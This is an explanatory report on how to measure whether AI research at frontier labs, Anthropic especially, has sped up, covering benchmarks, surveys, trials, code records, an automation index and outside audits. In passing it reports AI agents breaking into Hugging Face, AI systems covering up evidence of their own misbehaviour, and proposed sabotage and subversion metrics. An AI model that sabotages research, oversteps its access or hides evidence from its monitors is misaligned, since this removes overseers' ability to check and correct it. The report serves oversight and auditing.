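Epoch AI acknowledges that its original test assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous. If a developer's pace rises steadily from 15 points a year at the break to 42 points a year twelve months later, it gains 28.5 points that year, and the usual calculation gives a speedup of 1.9x. By the end of the year, though, the developer is moving at 2.8 times its old pace.

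A company can also speed up because it was behind. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index, Opus 4.1, was 5.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record. Its best score had risen by 18 points in those ten months, while the industry's best had risen by 12.5. Catching up may be easier than staying ahead, partly because a company that is behind already knows what is possible. A developer that has just taken the lead may therefore find it hard to keep up the same pace.

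The measured speed of progress depends on how the models are dated. Suppose a developer released a model on 1 October 2025, three months after finishing its training. On 1 October 2026 it finishes training another model, not yet released, that scores 28.5 points higher. If an analyst uses the release date for the old model and the end of training for the new one, the gain appears to have taken 12 months, which is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points a year. If the analyst uses the end of training for both, the gain took 15 months, so the pace is 22.8 points a year, or 1.5 times the baseline. Using release dates for both models avoids this mismatch, but it makes progress look slower if the company has started to hold models back for longer.

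Unreleased models pose the same problem of consistency. Including them gave METR a higher estimate than Anthropic's own, but adding them only for the recent period could exaggerate the acceleration if the company also had better unreleased models in the earlier one. METR found at least one old example, an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. Ideally, an assessor would have a complete list of the models trained in both periods, including the disappointing ones, but outsiders can't compile that list themselves.

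### The public speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI has found a clear acceleration across the industry, but it dates from 2024. Its first estimate, based on data going back to December 2021, was that scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. Epoch cautioned that the scores from before 2023 were highly uncertain.

In September 2026, Epoch AI used a different method, leaving out models from before 2023 and fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to older models that don't. The frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, about 2.3 times the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Most of the difference from the earlier estimate comes from the choice of baseline, since the two estimates of the recent pace are nearly the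 same.

The evidence that the trend in AI capabilities changed in 2024 is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the older models, tested its predictions for the following six months, added one more model, and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts poorly, although the researchers already knew which models to put in the reasoning group.

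Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. In that fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models after an initial jump. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch also checked that the acceleration wasn't just caused by companies releasing models more often, since frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is.

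A doubling in the pace of progress is weaker evidence of automated research because the pace already roughly doubled in 2024, before studies had conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. The likely causes of that speed-up were new reasoning methods, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and more computing power for each answer. A similar discovery by human researchers could double the pace again.

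By mid-2026, Epoch's series of released models had not shown a second acceleration starting in late 2025. Claude Fable 5, the last model in the fit, scored 162.5 in June, within a point of the straight line that began with OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. The public series therefore gives little support to METR's finding about Anthropic, though the finding could still be right, because a single company can speed up while the industry's frontier advances at a steady pace.

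### Time horizons as a second scale

METR's time horizon measures capability in units that are easier to understand. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original method. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software jobs that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needed. Researchers run a model on all the tasks, fit a curve to its success rate against task length, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself doesn't necessarily work for that long.

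Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts compare doubling times. A developer whose horizon doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven has an acceleration factor of 2x. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would be an acceleration of about 2.4x. But Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40% in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024. The estimates probably differ because they use different baselines and because METR changed its tasks in the January update.

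The two scales are broadly consistent. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, horizons should double about every four months. This agreement provides only limited reassurance, because both scales test many of the same models and depend heavily on programming.

The apparent speed of progress also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the highest on record, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Someone who needed reliable results might have concluded that progress had stalled.

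Time horizons can't currently settle whether Anthropic has sped up since October 2025, because METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia, writing after METR's November report, gives a latest value of roughly 17 hours, for April 2026. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, according to Todd, so there are few tasks on which a very capable model fails. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. If one model's true horizon were 20 hours and the next one's were 80, METR could hardly distinguish them with its current tasks, although the second model would be two doublings ahead.

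Some analysts have tried to get around this ceiling by converting AECI scores into horizons. Todd used this method to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview. The conversion can make an AECI score easier to understand, but it can't independently confirm the score, because it starts from the AECI and assumes that the old relationship between the two scales still holds.

### What these scales miss

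Benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that the scales measure, even if no developer trains on the benchmarks themselves. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

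Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, provides limited evidence of this. It showed no acceleration. On WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The evidence is limited because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

A model can also pass an automatic check without doing useful work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems in real software projects. According to METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. Scores overstate progress if later models pass more tests without writing more acceptable code, but could understate it if those models also improve in ways the tests don't measure.

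METR limits its estimate for Anthropic to "well specified tasks", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Much of AI research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, is not well specified, and a doubling in the rate of progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving twice as fast at that part of the work.

An index can also miss improvements that matter to researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses Model 2, which Anthropic reserved for internal use. Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points more than Mythos 5, which thezvi estimates is about a month's progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for a narrower purpose and so did not try to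 give it many general skills.

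## Measuring speed from staff surveys, experiments and work records

Benchmarks can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not whether AI is the reason. To find that out, an assessor has to study how the company's researchers work, and the easiest way to start is to survey them.

### Asking the staff

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The respondents reported a median speed change of 3x, but a median change in value of only 1.4x to 2x. METR asked about value in three ways, partly to check whether the answers were consistent: (1) how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, (2) how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to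 replace them, and (3) what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that she would have produced about half the value in one, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the first and third questions.

Reported gains in speed and value probably differ because people have different tasks in mind. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish her usual 40 hours of work in 30, and she spends the other ten building data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she can honestly report that she is 3.25 times as fast. On her usual work alone, she is about 1.3 times as fast. If the dashboards are worth as much to her team as 20 hours of her usual work, she has produced 1.5 times as much value. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's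 surveys think of all the tasks they now do with AI, like the researcher who reports 3.25x, and so overestimate their gains.

People also seem to be poor judges of their own productivity. METR's own employees, who know its earlier findings about this, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they had corrected for the usual overestimate, but their work may instead suit AI less well. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

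One way to test such claims is to ask people how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because employers receive most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, which would make respondents think harder about how much they would give up.

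Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5x for March 2027. This trend could be more reliable than the individual numbers if people exaggerate by the same proportion each time, which is a big assumption. The sample was also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the survey may have attracted AI enthusiasts.

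According to gentic.news, the 4x uplift that Anthropic's researchers reported from Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic also polled 18 researchers about the same model. With 18 randomly chosen respondents, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, which covers more than half of all the answers. With 130 respondents, the interval covers only about the middle fifth. But a larger poll doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake, and Anthropic's researchers were judging their own company's product.

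METR's main advice to AI companies is to define the question carefully, ask about value rather than speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers in preference to individual engineers and researchers. METR had criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and more polls followed in October on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers that month. An assessor could learn more from any such poll by seeing the exact questions, each team's response rate, and a list of what each respondent had worked on that month, and could then ask a manager which of those projects the team would have attempted without AI.

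### Experiments with and without AI

In 2025 METR compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measurements of how long their work took. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, since they might otherwise have saved it for the easy tasks or the hardest ones. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach 2026).

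METR collected those data between February and June 2025, and developers now use much better tools, so the result is mostly of historical interest as a measurement of AI. It is still a useful warning about surveys, because experienced developers who knew their projects well got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown, since the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group. When METR reported these numbers in February 2026, it said they were an unreliable signal and that the true speed-up was probably higher.

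The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A few missing tasks can greatly change the result. For example, a developer might have eight five-hour jobs on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour jobs that AI reduces to two hours each. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. If she submits only the eight ordinary jobs, the trial will show a saving of 5%. In METR's trial, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

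Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers had less reason to work without AI. METR still thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Working time has also become hard to define. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes, then spend another five checking the result. AI may appear to have saved nothing if she reports an hour for the task, but the task looks six times faster if she reports ten minutes. Neither answer is clearly wrong. If she runs several agents at once, she may not know how she divided her attention.

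The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have raised the average. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because developers may have held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

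METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, or assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

An AI company could run a better trial than METR because it has a full list of its researchers' tasks and can see when each agent started and stopped. It could also make participation part of the job. If a company had 1,000 researchers and AI doubled each one's output, taking AI away from 50 of them for a month would reduce that month's output by 2.5%. That loss would matter to a company in a race, but it is modest given that the company's own safety policy depends on the answer. The researchers might be out of practice at working without AI, however, so the trial would have to last long enough for them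 to readjust. It would also measure only how much faster people complete their work, and Amdahl's law and the shortage of compute still limit how much faster research as a whole can go.

### Counting code

Companies already keep detailed records of their code, so they can count how much is produced without surveying staff or taking away their tools. A common unit is the pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes and colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared codebase.

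*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It also gave them logs of who had used AI tools and when, which outsiders rarely get.

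He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the earliest users were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting AI, while comparable colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 10 to 12, the developer's gain from AI is about three pull requests a month.

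The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching twice the original level after about nine months of use. The estimated gain fell to 1.5x with strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. This is fairly strong evidence that AI helped, but He and colleagues can't say exactly how large the effect was because developers chose for themselves when and how much to use it.

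It is less clear how much more the company achieved. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is reassuring but is only weak evidence that the new features were worth building. The company had also made the number of pull requests its target, so developers had a reason to produce more of them even if they weren't useful.

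The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. At this company, the share of pull requests labeled "AI-created" rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while output only doubled. For a team that used to merge 100 pull requests a month, this would mean merging 200, with 180 by AI and 20 by people. A company whose output hadn't grown could report the same 90%.

In AI research, the link between code and progress is even weaker. One researcher might merge ten pull requests for experiments that all fail, while a colleague changes a single setting and saves a month of computing time. According to The State of AI, Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it described its eightfold rise in merged code as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

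Another option is to read the records of what people asked AI to do. METR (2026) used the Claude Code sessions of seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time AI had saved on each task. The estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code. Some of the higher estimates may come from people running more agents at once.

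Outsiders can count code only where companies publish it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of their pull requests contained traceable signs of AI-written code. The true share is probably higher, since people can use AI without leaving a trace. Human reviewers were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code without signs of AI. Epoch AI has studied how much effort OpenAI's engineers put in by going through 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, the company's coding agent. But Codex is a product, and the engineers may work quite differently on the private code that trains OpenAI's models.

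To infer research speed from code, an assessor would need records that connect each code change to its result. For example, the company could list every experiment it ran each month, the compute and staff time the experiment used, and whether the idea became part of a major training run. Comparing these lists over two years would show whether researchers were finding useful ideas more often or only testing more ideas. The company may be reluctant to share these lists, though, because the ideas that worked are among its most valuable secrets.

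### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that estimates what percentage of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. The index was an attempt to summarise Anthropic's internal records in a single figure that it could publish.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a US database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 occupations, but its tasks are too broad to track AI research. For example, one task is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve computers. Epoch therefore listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble, grouped them into six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each task.

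| Level | Epoch's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps to look something up or polish a text, but the work itself doesn't change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
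| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task after a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

So "leads" is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. Claude reads the logs, tests several explanations and writes a fix, while she steers it away from one wrong idea and approves the result. That would be AL4. If she had chosen each test herself and combined the results, it would be AL3. It would be AL5 only if Claude had noticed the slowdown, decided to deal with it, and tested and deployed a fix, all without her.

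Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. So at least 64% of the work was at AL3, where people still directed the AI closely.

Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and its own models made the ratings. Using models makes sense for so much text, but it means that Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's own contribution. The models might give AI too much credit, or misread a short message like "Claude fixed it" when a colleague had spent all day guiding the fix. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on another 72%. If the models mistook one-twelfth of the collaborative work for work that Claude led, the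 index would show Claude leading 26%.

Work records can also overstate AI's contribution, because an agent produces a long written record of its work, while two researchers who change a project's direction over lunch may not write anything down. If staff recorded more AI use in August than in February, part of the increase could come from better documentation.

The percentage also depends on how one weights large and small tasks. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person two hours while each of the other 74 would take ten, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but under 7% of the work in human hours. Weighting tasks by compute could give a different percentage again.

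If a lot of work was already close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have produced the rise from under 1% to 26%. The change would still matter for oversight, since people check less of the work along the way, but it wouldn't mean that Claude had become 26 times as useful. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure the extent of automation rather than the speed of research.

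Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index and third parties could validate the results. To repeat Anthropic's rating, an outsider would need all the records from which the company drew each month's sample, along with the rules for choosing and weighing tasks. The outsider would also need the exact instructions given to the rating model and the same version of that model, because a newer one might rate the same task differently.

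Repeating the calculation would only show that Anthropic had followed its method. To test whether the ratings are right, the outsider could have human experts rate a few hundred tasks without seeing the model's answers. A model from another company could rate the same tasks. The outsider should also interview some of the people who did the work, since they know things that were never recorded in Slack. Epoch admits that its scale is "quite subjective", so the experts would often disagree. If two experts differed on a quarter of the tasks, a small monthly change in the index would be very weak evidence of a real change.

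Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data and let them monitor measures like this one.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The metrics draw on surveys, experiments and work records because each source has different weaknesses. The last column of the table suggests how a company could publish each metric without explaining how it trains its models.

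| Metric | What it measures | What a company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | How well AI performs tasks such as reproducing papers or choosing ideas to test | Scores on known tests |
| 2. Team comparisons | How people, AI, and mixed teams perform on the same research tasks | The difference between the teams |
| 3. Sabotage drills | How often a company's checks catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | The overall detection rate, without the methods of attack |
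| 4. Misalignment tests | How far models deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | Scores for each type of behaviour |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given result needs than a year earlier | An industry-wide average |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | The questions, sample size and median answers |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | How AI takes part in decisions about research plans, training runs and releases | The share of such decisions in which AI took part |
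| 8. Researchers' time | How people divide their working time, according to tracking software | Hours in a few broad categories |
| 9. Defects | How much AI-produced code and analysis has faults, at different levels of oversight | Defect rates |
| 10. Subversion incidents | How often and how seriously AI has tried to undermine real research | The number of incidents at each level of severity |
| 11. Research staff | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Headcount by seniority |
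| 12. Use of compute | How the company divides compute between research activities | Percentages for a few broad uses |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of all AI R&D spending | One percentage |
| 14. AI permissions | What AI may do with or without human approval | Broad types of action |

Chan and colleagues consider the test scores in metric 1 to have low sensitivity and metrics 2, 3 and 4 to have low to moderate sensitivity. Several companies already publish misalignment results. For metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals. That is more cautious than the table. It may be necessary for compute use, since a competitor could learn from a detailed breakdown which line of research a company is prioritizing, though three broad percentages would reveal much less.

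Anthropic has published a few numbers of this kind. According to Mint, about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D, went to safety work in one week of July 2026. In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 in total. Readers can learn something about the company's priorities and oversight from these figures, but very little about how fast its research is going.

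Staff surveys, capital share and researchers' time are more directly relevant to speed and don't require a company to describe its algorithms. Chan and colleagues think surveys and capital share are relatively easy to collect, while tracking researchers' time takes more work and raises privacy concerns.

None of these numbers is enough on its own. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers, its capital share is 75%. If chip prices rise by half and it buys the same number of chips, the share goes up to about 82%, although it has automated nothing. An assessor who also knew that the number of researchers and how they spent their time had not changed would be much less likely to mistake this for automation.

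Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may leave out weak results or report them selectively. A company could reduce this risk by announcing in advance which metrics it will publish, exactly how they are defined, and when it will publish them. It could also let an outside assessor see the underlying records, even in months when the results are embarrassing.

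## What access an outside assessor needs

An outside assessor can check a company's numbers only if the company shows them the underlying records. The company might send them an unredacted report or let them work in its office. Such arrangements differ mainly in how much of the evidence the company selects.

### A ladder of access

The table lists seven kinds of access, starting with those that leave the most choice to the company.

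| Access | Speed claims the assessor can check | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the arithmetic is consistent, and how released models score | How the company counted, and how good its unreleased models are |
| Unredacted documents | Whether the evidence the company cites supports its conclusion | Evidence that the company never put in the document |
| Written questions | How the company chose its baseline, dates and survey wording | Evasive answers, and problems the assessor didn't think to ask about |
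| Interviews | Whether researchers' accounts match the official one | Mistakes that all the researchers share, such as overestimating their uplift |
| Supplied data | The acceleration factor, capital share or code count, by recalculation | Models and experiments that the company left out |
| Data the assessor queries directly | Whether the result survives other baselines and a full list of models | Work that nobody recorded, or that someone recorded under the wrong label |
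| Embedded work | Whether a practice, such as a promised slowdown, is really in force | Anything in the systems that remain off limits |

Suppose a company announces that its best model gained 28 index points this year and 14 the year before, so its pace has doubled. With only the published text, an assessor can check the arithmetic. The unredacted document identifies the models behind the two figures, and the company's written answers explain how it dated them. In an interview, a researcher mentions a strong model that the company abandoned a year ago because it was too expensive to run. The company's spreadsheet omits this model, so the acceleration factor calculated from the spreadsheet is still 2x. But an assessor who can search the company's test database finds that the abandoned model scored 4 points above the best model listed at the time. Including it changes the gains to 18 points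 in the first year and 24 in the second, which lowers the acceleration factor to 1.3x.

The assessor would probably not have searched for the abandoned model without the interview, so direct access to data doesn't make interviews unnecessary.

When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it had only documents, including a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's written answers to more than two dozen questions. This was enough for METR to fault the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and to object that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A review like this can show that an argument is weak, but to estimate how fast research was moving, METR needed the internal test scores, training data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided in the autumn.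 In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes this access as extensive but not unrestricted.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much confidence an assessment deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the company as a whole.

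- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice in the AI industry as of January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
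- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. An auditor at this level could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for claims about safety and security, and their four categories of risk don't include research speed. But the levels would give auditors much of what they need to assess speed, including information on training and compute allocation, governance records, and staff interviews. METR's autumn assessment resembles AAL-2 in its access to non-public information, although it addressed one question rather than the company's safety practices in general. Since nobody can yet provide AAL-4, anyone relying on an existing finding about research speed has to assume that the company didn't carefully set out to deceive the assessor.

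Three of the paper's contributors work at METR and another works at Epoch AI, so some of the people recommending more outside assessment do it professionally. But the paper's argument relies much less on their word than on a comparison with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories, which already see companies' confidential information under controlled terms.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI systems change often. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. An auditor could, for example, report that a developer's research pace has doubled and add that the estimate expires when the developer finishes training its next frontier model.

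### Which records answer which questions

In July 2026 METR set out the questions that outsiders should answer after AI agents misbehave and the access they might need. An assessment of research speed can also start with questions and request records afterwards. The basic questions are whether progress has sped up and why. According to Rodriguez, METR considered more compute, a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes at Anthropic besides AI help.

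| Question | Records that help to answer it | How the records could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has the pace of progress risen, and since when? | Test scores of every internal model, with the date its training ended | The company may have changed its test settings between models |
| Did extra compute cause the rise? | Compute ledgers, which list the chip-hours each project used | A project's label may not describe what its chips really did |
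| Did extra staff cause it? | Headcount by team, with start dates and transfers | Contractors may not appear |
| Did new data or a single discovery cause it? | Training logs and experiment records that show which changes went into each model | An old discovery may take months to affect a finished model |
| How much did AI help? | Logs of AI agents' work, and surveys with the exact questions and all the answers | People may have guided the agents without recording it |
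| Will the speed-up continue? | Internal forecasts and plans for future training runs | Staff may have revised the forecasts after seeing the results |

The assessor needs these records for the earlier period too. Suppose a company's training compute tripled this year and its pace of progress doubled. If the earlier records show that compute also tripled the year before, the same growth in compute had already supported the old pace, so something else probably caused the doubling. Similarly, a team's growth from 200 people to 300 may explain very little if it had grown from 130 to 200 the year before.

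The assessor should see scores for intermediate versions of internal models as well as finished ones. Otherwise, a company that used to test models only at the end of training and now tests them weekly might seem to have sped up merely because it detects improvements sooner.

### How to tell whether the records are complete

An assessor can recalculate every number in a spreadsheet without noticing that half of the experiments are missing. METR and Redwood Research ran into the problem of missing data when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been accidental, since a large company can lose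 track of its records. But if the researchers had left after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the less complete set.

One way to find gaps is random sampling. The assessor shouldn't draw the sample from the company's list of experiments, because an experiment that isn't on the list can never turn up in the sample. A better source is the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, which records every job automatically. The assessor picks jobs at random from the scheduler's log and asks for the matching experiment records. If the records omit a fraction *f* of all jobs, the chance that a sample of *n* jobs includes at least one of the missing ones is:

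chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the jobs are missing, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If 1% are missing, a sample of that size will do so only about 26% of the time, and the assessor would need to sample about 300 jobs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Missing even 1% of jobs may be too much if they include the company's largest training run. The assessor can make large jobs more likely to come up by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. A run that used 5% of the company's compute would then appear in a sample of 60 chip-hours about 95% of the time, even if it was only one job among 50,000.

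The scheduler's log could be incomplete too, so the assessor should compare it with what the company paid for. Suppose a company rents 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. Its logs show 40 million for research, 20 million for serving customers, and 8 million lost to repairs and idle time. The missing 4 million would be enough to run more than 5,500 chips all month. They may be a bookkeeping error, or they could be a substantial training run left out of the logs. If possible, the assessor should get the bill directly from the cloud provider, which wants to charge for every hour and has little reason to help hide any. If the company owns its chips, purchase records and electricity bills can provide a rougher check.

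However, reconciliation can't show what the chips were doing. If the company labels a training run as serving customers, the totals will still match. The assessor could look for jobs whose activity doesn't fit their label, since serving customers usually produces daily peaks, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night.

Interviews can reveal this sort of mislabelling, provided the company doesn't choose who is interviewed. An assessor could draw names at random from the staff list, including people who have recently changed teams, and ask each of them what they worked on in a particular month and which large projects are missing from the company's list. If 5% of the staff know about an omitted project and would mention it, 20 random interviews have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 60 have a 95% chance. The chance is much lower if the company lets only a handful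 of people know about the project.

Staff should be able to speak to an assessor without a manager present. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also wanted developers to publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. If an assessor can't interview staff in private, readers should at least know this, because it affects how much they can conclude from the absence of complaints.

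A company may also have incomplete records without knowing it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Agents now run many experiments and write the reports on them, so an assessor would be safer taking timings and compute use from systems the agents can't edit.

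### Checking a claimed slowdown

Companies have begun to claim that they are also slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might grow longer. He also wants Congress to impose a waiting period on the whole industry.

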